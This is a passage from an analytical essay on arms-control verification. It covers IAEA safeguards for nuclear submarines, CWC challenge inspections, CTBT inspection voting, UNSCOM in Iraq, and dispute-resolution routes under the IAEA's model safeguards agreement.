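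A state that tried the same bypass today would have a weak case. As Rockwood points out, paragraph 34(c) puts nuclear material under safeguards once a state produces or imports it in a form pure enough for fuel or enrichment, and does not exempt material meant for military use. The negotiators of INFCIRC/153 changed a draft of paragraph 14 so that nobody could read it as exempting material assigned to the military from the start. The procedure in paragraph 14 would have little purpose if a state could avoid it just by calling its uranium military on arrival.

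### Australia, Brazil and South Korea

Australia may be the first state to complete the procedure. Under AUKUS, its partnership with Britain and the United States, it plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones. According to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), it will acquire complete submarines, and welded power units for boats built in Australia. The agency checked the planned construction site in May 2023 and has since used complementary access and environmental sampling in connection with the programme. It was discussing with Australia how to verify the nuclear material before safeguards stop and when they should resume.

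Welded units make diversion harder because Australia would have to cut open a reactor and process the fuel in a plant it does not have before it could use the uranium in a weapon. Inspectors can look for such a plant under Australia's Additional Protocol. The welds also make it hard to confirm how much uranium is inside without learning about the design, so the agency will probably want to take measurements or apply seals before the unit reaches Australia.

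Brazil plans to enrich the uranium and make the fuel itself, so more of the work will take place on its own territory. Article 13 of its safeguards agreement, which also covers Argentina, replaces paragraph 14. It provides for "special procedures" instead of the non-application of safeguards, because the two countries regard submarine propulsion as a peaceful use. Rockwood finds that Brazil must still declare the material and facilities, and cannot limit the agency's access until Brazil and the agency have agreed on the procedures. The agency is in a weaker position than in Australia because Brazil has no Additional Protocol, which would help inspectors look for hidden plants.

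Brazil told the agency in December 2021 that it wanted to start talks on these procedures, according to a second 2024 IAEA report also titled *Naval nuclear propulsion*. There is plenty of time for the talks because Brazil's first nuclear submarine is now due in 2038, 13 years late (Petrov, 2026, *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*).

In late 2025, South Korea became the third such state to seek nuclear submarines, according to *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation* (Rauf, 2026). It has formally notified the agency that it wants talks under Article 14 of its agreement, according to *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (The Korea Times, 2026). In his first report on the plan, in November 2026, Grossi expressed satisfaction with South Korea's cooperation, a foreign ministry official told the Korean news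 site Pressian. The talks will continue in 2027, according to the same article, *李 정부 '핵추진잠수함' 청신호?* (이, 2026).

China has repeatedly put the Australian plan on the Board's agenda, arguing that the NPT does not allow nuclear-weapon states to transfer weapons-grade uranium to a state without nuclear weapons. Britain replied for the three partners in *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), a speech published by its foreign ministry, the FCDO. It said that the treaty permits transfers at any level of enrichment if they are not for nuclear weapons and respect the relevant safeguards obligations.

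The partners have the better argument on the treaty's wording. Articles I and II of the NPT ban the transfer of nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosive devices, and help in making them, but do not ban the transfer of nuclear material for a reactor. The Australian Embassy in Vienna notes that the partners' own agreement, in force since January 2025, allows them to transfer nuclear material to Australia only once Australia has an Article 14 arrangement with the agency.

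The critics have a stronger case on procedure. According to Mayhew, who has written several rebuttals of claims against AUKUS, they have mainly asked for a special committee of the Board to negotiate a model arrangement. They have a precedent, because a committee open to all members negotiated INFCIRC/153 itself. The partners answer that the agency's Statute lets it negotiate with a member directly and in confidence. That is a good reason to keep a reactor's design secret, but not the rules on when safeguards stop, what the state reports and when inspectors return. Later applicants will want the same terms, and the Australian and Brazilian arrangements will set precedents for all of them, according to an article in InDepthNews. Rockwood suggests putting the main terms in one document and the confidential details in another.

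The Board's power over an arrangement is also unclear. In 1978 Australia asked whether such cases would come before the Board. The Director General replied that the Secretariat must report them and that the Board would "take the appropriate action", which did not settle whether an arrangement needs the Board's approval. Subsidiary arrangements do not need approval, but they are an imperfect comparison because they only fill in details within an agreement that the Board has approved, whereas a paragraph 14 arrangement stops safeguards from applying to some material. The partners have promised to send Australia's arrangement to the Board "for appropriate action", which leaves the same question open.

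Australia had not reached an arrangement by September 2026. At the Board's meeting that November, the submarine plans of Australia, Brazil and South Korea were separate agenda items, according to the statements listed in the Australian Embassy in Vienna's *IAEA Board of Governors 2026* (2026).

### Private property and warrants

Many of the sites inspectors want to visit belong to companies. The state is responsible if a company refuses entry, so the government needs the power under its own law to get inspectors onto private property.

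The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that government safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses them entry. They can get an administrative warrant without evidence of a violation by showing that they chose the business under a neutral inspection plan.

Congress used the same approach in its 1998 law on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The U.S. Code's *Authority to conduct inspections* bars any inspection not authorised by the US National Authority, the government's contact point for the Convention. Under the Code, an owner may refuse consent, and the government may not give up the owner's right to do so in an agreement on how inspectors will visit a particular plant.

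If an owner refuses an inspection, the government can ask a judge for a warrant. It must give the judge the information the Convention's inspectorate has provided about its reasons for choosing the site. The judge must issue an administrative warrant "promptly" if the government's sworn statement meets the conditions in the U.S. Code. Another section of the Code makes it illegal to wilfully block an authorised inspection. An owner can therefore delay a routine inspection but probably not prevent it.

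A challenge inspection could be more difficult. When the US Senate approved the Convention in 1997, it required the government to get a criminal search warrant for such an inspection if the owner refuses consent. The government must then show probable cause, and another country's accusation may not be enough, especially if it rests on intelligence that the accuser will not reveal in court because it wants to protect its sources.

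The Convention partly allows for constitutional limits on inspections. In a challenge inspection, a state must give the greatest degree of access it can, taking into account its constitutional obligations on property rights and searches. If a judge refused a warrant, the United States would not automatically breach the Convention, but it would have to offer inspectors another way to resolve the concern. INFCIRC/153 has no similar exception.

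Congress used the same sequence, consent first and then a warrant, in its 2006 law on the US Additional Protocol. Such a law works only if courts can issue a warrant within the protocol's short notice periods.

Britain made access simpler than the United States did, where the law starts from the owner's right to refuse. The Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000, in force since 2004, gives IAEA inspectors rights of access under British law (section 5). It also lets British officials enter premises in connection with the information that the protocol requires (section 4) and search for evidence (section 8). The Act restricts disclosure of the information and sets penalties for offences. Parliament could create these rights by ordinary statute because Britain has no written constitution that overrides one.

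### Refusing inspections for national security

The nuclear-weapon states also keep some places closed to the IAEA for security reasons. Britain's voluntary-offer agreement, as quoted by Rockwood, covers its nuclear material "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only". The US agreement excludes facilities associated with activities of direct national security significance, and the US Additional Protocol has a similar exclusion. The IAEA accepted these terms when it concluded the agreements, so a state that relies on them does not violate its agreement. The exclusions also weaken verification less than they would in other states, because inspectors are not trying to show that Britain or the United States has no nuclear weapons.

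The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same rules to all parties, whether or not they have chemical weapons. All must give up the weapons, and none may make reservations to the Convention's articles. But the United States created an exception for itself in the U.S. Code, under which the President "may deny a request to inspect any facility" in the country on finding that the inspection may threaten national security interests. The exception covers both routine and challenge inspections.

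Using this power to keep inspectors out altogether would breach the Convention. Article IX requires a state to permit a challenge inspection that goes ahead under the treaty's procedures. The state may use managed access to protect its national security, but it must still try to answer the inspectors' question. The American provision requires any refusal to be "consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons", but it leaves that judgement to the President, and domestic law does not excuse a breach of the treaty.

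The law permits the President to refuse an inspection but does not require it. Even if no President ever refuses one, the power can do harm, because another government that wants to keep inspectors out can claim the same right, and the United States would find it hard to object. Congress could have protected the same secrets by letting the President order managed access rather than refuse the inspection.

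## Deciding who may start or stop an inspection

The American exception lets the president alone stop an inspection. Treaties normally place that power elsewhere. The IAEA can carry out a special inspection at a new site only if the state agrees or the Board urgently calls for it, and disputes over access begin only after the agency has requested it. Other negotiators have tried to settle in advance who may demand an inspection and who may block it.

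### Challenge inspections, hour by hour

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article IX of the Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, gives every party the right to request a challenge inspection "of any facility or location" under another party's control. The OPCW's staff cannot start one themselves, as the Director-General reminded governments in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). Parties should first try to clear up a doubt by asking each other, and the party asked has ten days to reply, but they may skip this step.

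The accuser sends its request to the Director-General and the OPCW's Executive Council at the same time. The request includes the site's type and size, the point of entry into the country, and the suspected breach with the supporting information. The accuser can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors arrive. The Director-General has one hour to acknowledge the request.

The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It may do so only if three quarters of all its members vote that the request is "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the Convention. The accuser and the accused take no part in the decision. The Council has 41 members, according to The Moscow Times (2021), so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. The inspection goes ahead if eleven members abstain or are absent. If the accuser and the accused both hold seats, nine others are enough.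 The Council's discussions may not delay preparations for the inspection.

Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex then sets the timetable. The deadlines below are for an undeclared site, and hour 0 is when the team arrives at the point of entry.

| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The Director-General gives the accused state the request and the location |
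| Hour 12 | The state starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| Hour 24 | The state accepts the boundary the accuser has drawn, or proposes another |
| Hour 36 | The state brings the team to the boundary, where it can watch the exits and take samples from a 50-metre strip outside |
| Hour 108 | The state gives the team access inside the boundary |
| 84 hours after access begins | The inspection ends, unless the state agrees to extend it |

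A state that objects to the accuser's boundary can propose another, but the new boundary must enclose the whole of the old one. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the state's boundary applies. The state must still give access to the area the accuser asked for, so disputing the boundary only gains it time.

The 12 hours' notice and the 108 hours together give a state up to five days between learning the location and letting inspectors in. For most declared facilities, it has to bring inspectors to the boundary within 24 hours and let them in after a briefing of no more than three hours.

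Five days is more likely to be too long when inspectors are looking for a small laboratory than when they are looking for a factory. Nobody has to log traffic leaving the site for the first 24 hours after the state learns the location, and for up to a day after that the state may keep the log itself. Once inspectors reach the exits, they can check departing lorries but not people or their private cars, so someone could carry out documents or a few flasks. A production line is much harder to move, and the chemicals leave residues in pipes, drains and soil.

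The team sends a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its base. After the final report, the Council considers whether the accused state broke the Convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. An accuser that abused this right may have to pay some of the costs.

### Why no state has asked for one

No party has requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Some parties have suspected breaches and still not requested one. The United States, for example, has publicly accused both Iran and Russia of breaches.

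*Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) gives two reasons why no government requested a challenge inspection in Syria after new reports of chemical attacks emerged there in 2014, during the war. Governments seem to have thought a formal request was politically too risky, and a failed inspection could have damaged the procedure itself. Trapp, who worked at the OPCW for 13 years, also writes that the organization's Executive Council decided nearly everything by consensus for its first 15 years and put off what it could not agree on. A government used to working that way would find it hard to start with a challenge inspection, the Convention's most confrontational tool.

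The accuser also takes a risk, because it has to show some of its evidence, and if inspectors find nothing, the accused state can cite their report against every later accusation. The longer the procedure goes unused, the more dramatic the first request will look.

Some critics think governments should have accepted that risk. On 14 April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites after a chemical attack at Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one target. A request would have been lawful, and the Council was very unlikely to find the 31 votes needed to stop it. But an inspection might not have settled much, because OPCW inspectors had visited one of the targets, the Barzah research centre in Damascus,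 the previous November and had reported no activity that broke the Convention. Another clean report would have embarrassed the coalition without showing who had attacked Douma.

The OPCW's 2022 *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* describes challenge inspections as "key deterrent elements". They can deter even if they are never used, because a state planning a secret factory cannot be sure that its rivals won't request one. But no state has made a request in nearly 30 years, so such a state can reasonably guess that its rivals won't.

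Practical gaps weaken the threat further. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 parties had not named a point of entry, although the inspection timetable starts when the team arrives at one. Another 29 issued inspectors with visas for a year or less, although the Convention requires two years, and 20 had given no usable information about visas. The OPCW also has trouble keeping experienced inspectors, because they normally have to leave after seven years. Since November 2024 the Director-General has been able to rehire them.

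### What the OPCW does instead

Most of the OPCW's inspections are routine visits to declared sites, which check what states have declared and don't require anyone to make an accusation. The OPCW carried out more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014, according to the American Chemical Society.

Governments that suspect a breach often ask for an explanation. In March 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden used Article IX to question Russia, through the Executive Council, about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. Russia replied after eight days, within the ten-day limit. France wrote to the Council about the matter again on 4 May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). Governments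 that are still dissatisfied can ask for a group of experts, a special session of the Council and, after 60 days, a special session of all the parties, but none of these steps gives inspectors access to a building.

The third substitute is a mission that the state accepts. The OPCW has sent such missions to Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain, and the largest were in Syria. In 2014 the Director-General set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons there, and a separate team to examine gaps in Syria's declaration. Both worked with the consent of Assad's government.

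Governments gained a stronger tool when Syria joined the Convention in 2013. The Council told the OPCW's staff to inspect any further site that a party linked to Syria's weapons programme, unless the Director-General thought it unwarranted or the parties settled the matter by consultation. Trapp points out that the Council could not stop such an inspection. No party ever used this tool either, so the Council's power to block other inspections cannot be the main thing that deters accusers.

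Consent got inspectors into the country sooner but left their methods open to attack as improvised or biased. The parties had never negotiated terms of reference for the two teams, whose work depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support. The Fact-Finding Mission also could not name the attackers. The Security Council created a joint UN and OPCW body to do so in 2015, but after the body blamed Syrian forces, Russia vetoed its renewal. In June 2018, the Convention's parties gave the task to the OPCW's staff, with 82 states voting in favor, but the vote left the membership divided.

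After Assad fell in December 2024, it became clear that the consent-based visits had missed parts of Syria's chemical weapons programme. The new government amended the country's declaration on 15 June 2026 to add facilities, munitions and storage sites that its predecessor had hidden, according to the monitoring group SNHR. The OPCW's staff had said for years that the declaration was incomplete, but they did not know where the undeclared sites were.

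Even a willing government cannot always move quickly. In Syria, weapons experts from the former regime told the new authorities about an undeclared location in August 2025, but inspectors had to wait until January 2026 for the information they needed to travel safely (OPCW, 2026). In November 2026 the OPCW was also missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, mainly because of unpaid American contributions, and might have to pause its destruction work in Syria, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026).

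### From a yearly number to a vote: nuclear tests

Negotiators on nuclear testing first tried to agree on a quota of inspections. A quota lets each side decide when to inspect, and the other side knows the maximum number of inspections it will have to accept. New START, the last US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, later used quotas.

In December 1962, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered President Kennedy two or three inspections a year. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator had said this would be enough. Kennedy answered that the negotiator had mentioned eight to ten. By early 1963 the United States had lowered its demand to seven, while the Soviet Union stayed at three (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*).

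Inspections were needed because seismology could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley describes the two proposed quotas, three and seven visits a year, as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, rather than the results of a calculation. The Soviet Union also saw every visit as an opportunity for spying. Suppose instruments recorded 70 unexplained tremors in a year, one of them a secret test. Inspectors choosing at random would have a 4% chance of picking the right one with three visits and a 10% chance with seven. Both chances are low, so the value of either quota depended on other evidence to narrow the list. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, so agreeing on five visits might not have saved the ban.

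The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions, replaced the quota with a vote. Any party may request an inspection, based on data from the treaty's monitoring stations or information it has lawfully gathered by its own technical means. The Director-General passes the request to the accused state within six hours, and that state has 72 hours to explain itself. The treaty's 51-member Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of the request, and the inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 members vote for it. The team must then reach the country within six days of the request. It may search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for 60 days, or 130 with an extension.

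The test-ban treaty reverses the rule for chemical weapons. Blocking a chemical weapons challenge inspection takes 31 of 41 votes, so a member that doesn't vote helps the accuser. A test-ban inspection needs 30 of 51 votes to go ahead, so 22 members can defeat it just by not voting for it. The treaty divides the seats among six regions, and the three largest groups hold 29 between them. An accuser therefore needs support from at least four regions, and it has four days to get it.

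The 30-vote threshold was a late compromise. The United States had wanted a simple majority of 26, and China had wanted two thirds, or 34. China, like the Soviet Union before it, feared that rivals would use inspections to spy. The drafters made an inspection easier to continue than to start. After the team's first progress report, due within 25 days, the inspection continues unless a majority of the whole Council votes to end it. By then the members have findings to judge, not just an accusation, so it makes sense that those who want to stop must win the majority.

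No Council has ever voted on an inspection, because the treaty is not in force. It cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and those that have not include the United States, China, India and Pakistan. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The monitoring network already operates and detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, but nobody can demand an inspection based on its data. The organisation preparing for the treaty held its most recent large-scale rehearsal of an inspection in Jordan in 2014, with a host that wanted it to succeed.

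### Iraq: inspectors who chose for themselves

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council took the decision to start an inspection in Iraq away from governments almost entirely. Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire, required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. It gave the nuclear work to the IAEA and the rest to a new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM. Inspectors could go to the sites Iraq declared and to any others that UNSCOM designated. No other state had to make an accusation or vote on individual visits. Iraq accepted the terms, but under sanctions that would last until it complied.

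Iraq resisted within weeks. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots when nuclear inspectors tried to photograph lorries carrying equipment for enriching uranium. In August the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 707, which condemned Iraq's violations and demanded unrestricted access, including the right to fly over the country. The next month, Iraqi forces held a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because they had found papers on the nuclear weapons programme and would not hand them back.

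The later disputes were over exceptions. Iraq called some sites "sensitive" because they belonged to its security services or the Republican Guard. In June 1996 UNSCOM's head, Rolf Ekéus, agreed that inspectors at such a site would wait for a senior Iraqi official, and that only four inspectors would then enter. Ekéus wanted to respect Iraq's legitimate security concerns, but inspectors complained that guards used the wait to remove material. In 1997 Iraq closed a further category, "presidential" sites, to inspectors altogether.

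In February 1998, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan went to Baghdad and negotiated access to eight presidential sites for inspectors accompanied by senior diplomats. The teams visited all eight that spring and found that Iraq had largely emptied them. The agreement upheld the principle of access, but Iraq had already had months to clear the buildings. A short delay may not matter much at a factory, but these inspectors were looking partly for documents, which are easier to remove than factory equipment.

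Iraq's complaint that inspectors were spies turned out to be partly true. UNSCOM depended on governments for experts and intelligence. It used radio scanners to learn how Iraqi guards moved material ahead of its visits, which was plausibly related to its task. But in early 1999, American newspapers, citing US officials, reported that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security communications for its own purposes, and had hidden equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system without telling the commission.

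By then the inspectors had left Iraq, which had stopped cooperating in the autumn of 1998. UNSCOM withdrew its staff that December, hours before American and British bombing began. The targets included the security organisations that protected Saddam Hussein, so it looked as though information from inspections had been used to choose them. Iraq had been obstructing inspections since 1991 for other reasons, but the spying gave it a respectable reason to refuse them and lost UNSCOM much of its remaining support on the Security Council. No UN weapons inspector worked in Iraq under the Council's resolutions for almost four years after the withdrawal.

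In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, which employed its inspectors through the UN instead of borrowing them from governments. Its head, the former IAEA chief Blix, insisted that governments could give it intelligence but would get none in return. These arrangements guard against governments using inspections to spy better than a promise of confidentiality does, although they cannot stop a determined intelligence service from recruiting an inspector.

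In November 2002 Resolution 1441 gave Iraq "a final opportunity" to comply. It ended the special treatment of presidential sites and let inspectors interview people without Iraqi officials present. Inspectors returned that month, and in early December they entered a presidential palace in Baghdad after waiting only minutes. By March 2003 UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. It had found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and had begun destroying them. It found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons, and the IAEA found no revived nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded anyway, and their own search afterwards found no stockpiles.

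Iraq is the best evidence that inspectors who choose their own sites can find what a state is hiding. In 1995, the UN inspectors, UNSCOM, forced Iraq to admit to a biological weapons programme it had denied. But Iraq let them in only after a military defeat, and under sanctions and the threat of further attack. Few states will ever voluntarily let inspectors choose their own sites.

### What a dataset of treaties adds

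Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre keeps a database of arms control agreements. About 60 people spent two days analysing it in April 2026, and two of the resulting papers are relevant to who should inspect.

Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, sorted 99 verification mechanisms from 31 agreements by the type of inspector. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms. In treaties among three or more states, the parties inspected each other in 53% of mechanisms, a body created by the treaty inspected in 26%, and an existing outside body inspected in 21%. International bodies of either kind had access to broader areas, while parties inspecting each other tended to look more closely at particular items, such as individual missiles.

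International bodies also carried out nine of the 13 challenge mechanisms, but only about a fifth of all mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters when the parties are adversaries. That is plausible, but 13 cases are few, and they are not independent because several can come from one treaty. The data also cover what treaties provide for rather than what happened, so a challenge mechanism that nobody has ever used counts as much as one used every month.

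*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored the same 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features, including the depth of access and whether a state can delay or reject an inspection. New START scored 56.84 and its predecessor START I scored 58.69, while the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, scored 18.82. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions. The paper attributes the highest scores to political symmetry between Washington and Moscow, which had similar reasons to demand strict checks and similar means to carry them out.

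The ranking depends partly on the weights. Wan and colleagues gave the most weight to the number of mechanisms, which favours long, detailed treaties, and to the depth of access. Readers can change the weights in an interactive tool. They also found that agreements among many states have weaker verification, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which scored 48.82, is a prominent exception. Both papers describe what states have agreed to, and neither tests whether one kind of inspector catches more cheating.

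### The four designs compared

| Design | Who may ask | Who may block | How fast | In practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | Any party | 31 of 41 Council members, within 12 hours | At undeclared sites, access within 108 hours of arrival; at most declared facilities, about 27 | No requests since 1997 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Any party | 22 of 51 Council members, by not voting in favour | Decision within 96 hours of the request, arrival within six days | Treaty not in force |
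| Yearly quota, 1962–63 talks | Either side, up to the agreed number | Nobody, until the quota runs out | Never settled | Talks failed, with Moscow offering three and Washington asking for seven |
| Security Council resolutions on Iraq | The inspectors themselves | Nobody in law, unless the Security Council changed its resolutions | At once, often without notice | Major discoveries, repeated obstruction, and no inspections under the resolutions from December 1998 to November 2002 |

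## Resolving a dispute over access

A state can still refuse to let inspectors in, however the treaty starts an inspection. INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model agreement, sets out what can happen next in paragraphs 18 to 22.

| Route | Who can start it | What it can lead to | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation (20) | Either side | An agreed solution | No deadline |
| Hearing by the Board (21) | The state | A discussion in which the state takes part | The Board is not neutral |
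| Arbitration (22) | Either side | A ruling that binds both sides | Not available against a Board finding under paragraph 19 |
| Urgent call (18) | The Board, on a report from the Director General | A demand that the state act without delay | The IAEA cannot force entry |
| Finding on diversion (19) | The Board, on information from the Director General | A report to the Security Council, and the IAEA's own sanctions | The state must have a fair chance to reassure the Board |

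The Board does not have to wait for talks or a tribunal to finish before it acts.

### Consultation, the Board and a tribunal

Suppose a state refuses inspectors access to a declared store of highly enriched uranium, saying that the agency has misread the agreement. Under paragraph 20, either side can call for consultations, and the other must take part. Fisher and Mayhew think this kind of diplomacy, including back channels and closed sessions, has mostly worked.

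If the state and the agency cannot settle the dispute themselves, the state can ask the Board to consider the question, and the Board must invite the state to join the discussion. This right matters most to a state without one of the Board's 35 seats. The agency needs no matching right, because the Director General can report to the Board anyway. But the Board is not an independent judge, because it governs the agency.

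Arbitration can settle a dispute over access. The state and the agency each name an arbitrator, and those two elect a third as chairman. If one side has not named its arbitrator within 30 days of the request, either side can ask the President of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, to appoint one. The President can also appoint the chairman if the first two arbitrators have not agreed on one within another 30 days. Two members make a quorum, and any decision needs two votes. A state therefore cannot block the case by failing to name an arbitrator, nor can its arbitrator do so by staying away or dissenting.

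A state would find it hard to block arbitration but could easily delay it. Letting both 30-day periods run out delays the tribunal by two months, plus the time the President takes, and paragraph 22 sets no deadline for the ruling. The agency aims to detect diversion within one month, so arbitration is too slow to protect the store in this example. But it could settle what the agreement means, so that the two sides do not have the same argument at the next visit.

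The ICJ itself has a much smaller role than its President. Safeguards agreements do not send disputes to the Court, and only states can be parties to a case there, so the IAEA can neither sue nor be sued in it. The NPT does not give the Court jurisdiction either. Article XVII of the IAEA Statute does let the Board or the General Conference ask the Court for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises the request. The opinion would not be binding, but it could clarify a term in the Statute for all members, whereas an arbitral ruling binds only the IAEA and one state.

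### Why nobody has used arbitration

Neither the IAEA nor any state had ever invoked arbitration under a safeguards agreement when Fisher and Mayhew reviewed the record in 2022, and none appears to have done so by December 2026. Iran brought an international claim over its nuclear sites in 2026, but against the United States, which it accused of military aggression. The claim rests on the 1981 Algiers Accords between the two countries, not the safeguards agreement, according to INP's *Iran moves international tribunal against US attacks on its nuclear site* (2026).

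One reason for the lack of use is that paragraph 22 excludes the most serious disputes. A state cannot ask a tribunal to review a Board finding under paragraph 19, or any action the Board takes because of it. The negotiators of INFCIRC/153 debated whether arbitrators should hear disputes about possible diversion and decided that this would weaken the IAEA's own power to judge non-compliance. The exclusion also makes practical sense, because a finding under paragraph 19 means that the IAEA cannot verify something, and a tribunal ruling against the finding would not change that. But it leaves a state without an independent judge in the disputes where it most wants one.

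Fisher and Mayhew go too far in concluding that arbitration was impossible in all six cases of non-compliance up to 2022 because in each of them the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. The exclusion applies only once the Board has made its finding, so in 1993 North Korea or the agency could have asked for a tribunal during the seven weeks between the request for a special inspection and the finding. The Board based its 2011 finding against Syria on the country's failure to declare a reactor. Findlay (2015) points out in *Proliferation Alert!* that this finding did not rest on paragraph 19, so Syria could have argued that the exclusion did not cover it, though the negotiators' purpose counts against that reading.

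The other reason is political. Fisher and Mayhew expect any request for arbitration to be seen as a hostile act. A loss would damage the agency's credibility and might lead other states to bring weak cases of their own. Fisher and Mayhew would still keep the procedure for cases where diplomacy fails, for example when a state has hindered inspectors for so long that they cannot do their jobs.

The general case for arbitration is sound, but prolonged obstruction is a poor example because it is urgent and paragraph 18 gives the Board a faster remedy. Arbitration would work better for a recurring legal question that does not depend on secret evidence. Going to a tribunal carries some risk for the agency, but avoiding one lets states dispute its reading of the agreement indefinitely.

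### Early design information: a question for arbitrators

The dispute over Code 3.1, which began when Iran went back to the old version in March 2007, fits that description. Article 42 of Iran's agreement requires design information "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced into a new facility". The subsidiary arrangements set a specific deadline, which under the old version was normally 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The modified version counts from the decision to build, so for a reactor that takes six years to complete, the deadline falls about five and a half years earlier.

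In March 2009 the IAEA's Legal Adviser gave the Board an opinion on the dispute. France had asked for it, according to a leaked American diplomatic cable, *09UNVIEVIENNA93* (2009). Iran had stopped updating the design information for the IR-40, a heavy water reactor under construction at Arak, and had announced a power plant at Darkhovin without declaring it to the agency.

The Legal Adviser was reluctant to call such failures a breach of the agreement itself, partly because the agency had accepted the old version as satisfying Article 42 for about 22 years, until the Board changed it in 1992. The Legal Adviser also pointed out that more than 60 states with little nuclear material, and 27 NPT parties with no safeguards agreement in force, did not yet have a similar duty.

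The long use of the old version is good evidence that 180 days can count as "as early as possible", but it does not show that a state may return to 180 days after agreeing to an earlier date. The figures for other states support Iran's case even less, because Iran had accepted the modified version and those states never had.

Iran also used Code 3.1 to keep inspectors out of Arak. In April 2007 it wrote that, under the old version, there was no reason to verify a plant's design so early in construction. The Legal Adviser rejected this because Code 3.1 governs when a state submits its design information, whereas Article 48 gives the agency a continuing right to check that information at any stage of construction. Refusing the visit was therefore inconsistent with the safeguards agreement, not just with the subsidiary arrangements. Iran had let inspectors in by September 2009, ElBaradei (2009)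 told the Board in *Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei*.

Later that month Iran disclosed the enrichment plant it was building at Fordow. Iran should have declared the plant when it decided to build it under the modified version, but under the old version it could say that it had disclosed the plant early.

Iran applied the modified version again under the 2015 nuclear deal and stopped on 23 February 2021. In June 2026 the IAEA reported that, among states with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive agreement, only Iran did not apply the modified version. The agency called this contrary to the agreement, a firmer position than its Legal Adviser had taken in 2009.

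A tribunal could have decided years ago whether Iran was free to go back to the old version and, if not, whether doing so breached the agreement. The agency would probably have won on the first question. It would have been much less certain to win on the second, and the Legal Adviser's opinion would have been Iran's best evidence.

### Urgent calls and findings on diversion

A state can challenge the Board's urgent call for action under paragraph 18 before a tribunal, since paragraph 22 excludes only findings under paragraph 19. The state is still supposed to act while the dispute is pending. If it does not, the Board can judge it on a clear refusal, as with North Korea in 1993.

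The Board can then turn to paragraph 19, which requires it to find only that the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", not that the state diverted anything. The drafters chose this double negative deliberately. According to a review of the negotiations cited in Carlson (2022), *IAEA safeguards*, they thought it unrealistic to expect the agency to prove diversion and wanted the Board to be able to act without "a definitive finding of non-compliance".

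They also wanted to protect states from trivial complaints. The Board must therefore consider how much assurance the safeguards already provide, and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to supply any missing assurance. A state that ignores this opportunity gives the Board a further reason to act.

A finding allows the Board to report the state to the Security Council under Article XII.C of the Statute. The Council's responses have varied. The Board reported Libya in 2004 for information only, as it had Romania, because both governments had cooperated. The Council imposed sanctions on Iran ten months after the Board's report, but it took 13 years to impose them on North Korea, and did so only after a nuclear test. Findlay records that the Council had done nothing about Syria's reactor four years after the Board reported it.

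### What counts as non-compliance, and how much proof it takes

Article XII.C uses the word "non-compliance" without defining it, and INFCIRC/153 does not use the word. The Secretariat's draft of paragraph 19 referred to compliance, but the negotiators removed the reference.

The IAEA's 2022 glossary, which has no legal status, defines non-compliance as "a violation by a State of its obligations under its safeguards agreement". Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, quotes this definition and notes that neither the Board nor the General Conference has tried to agree on a definition. Carlson prefers a narrower meaning from the law of treaties, a material breach, which violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose.

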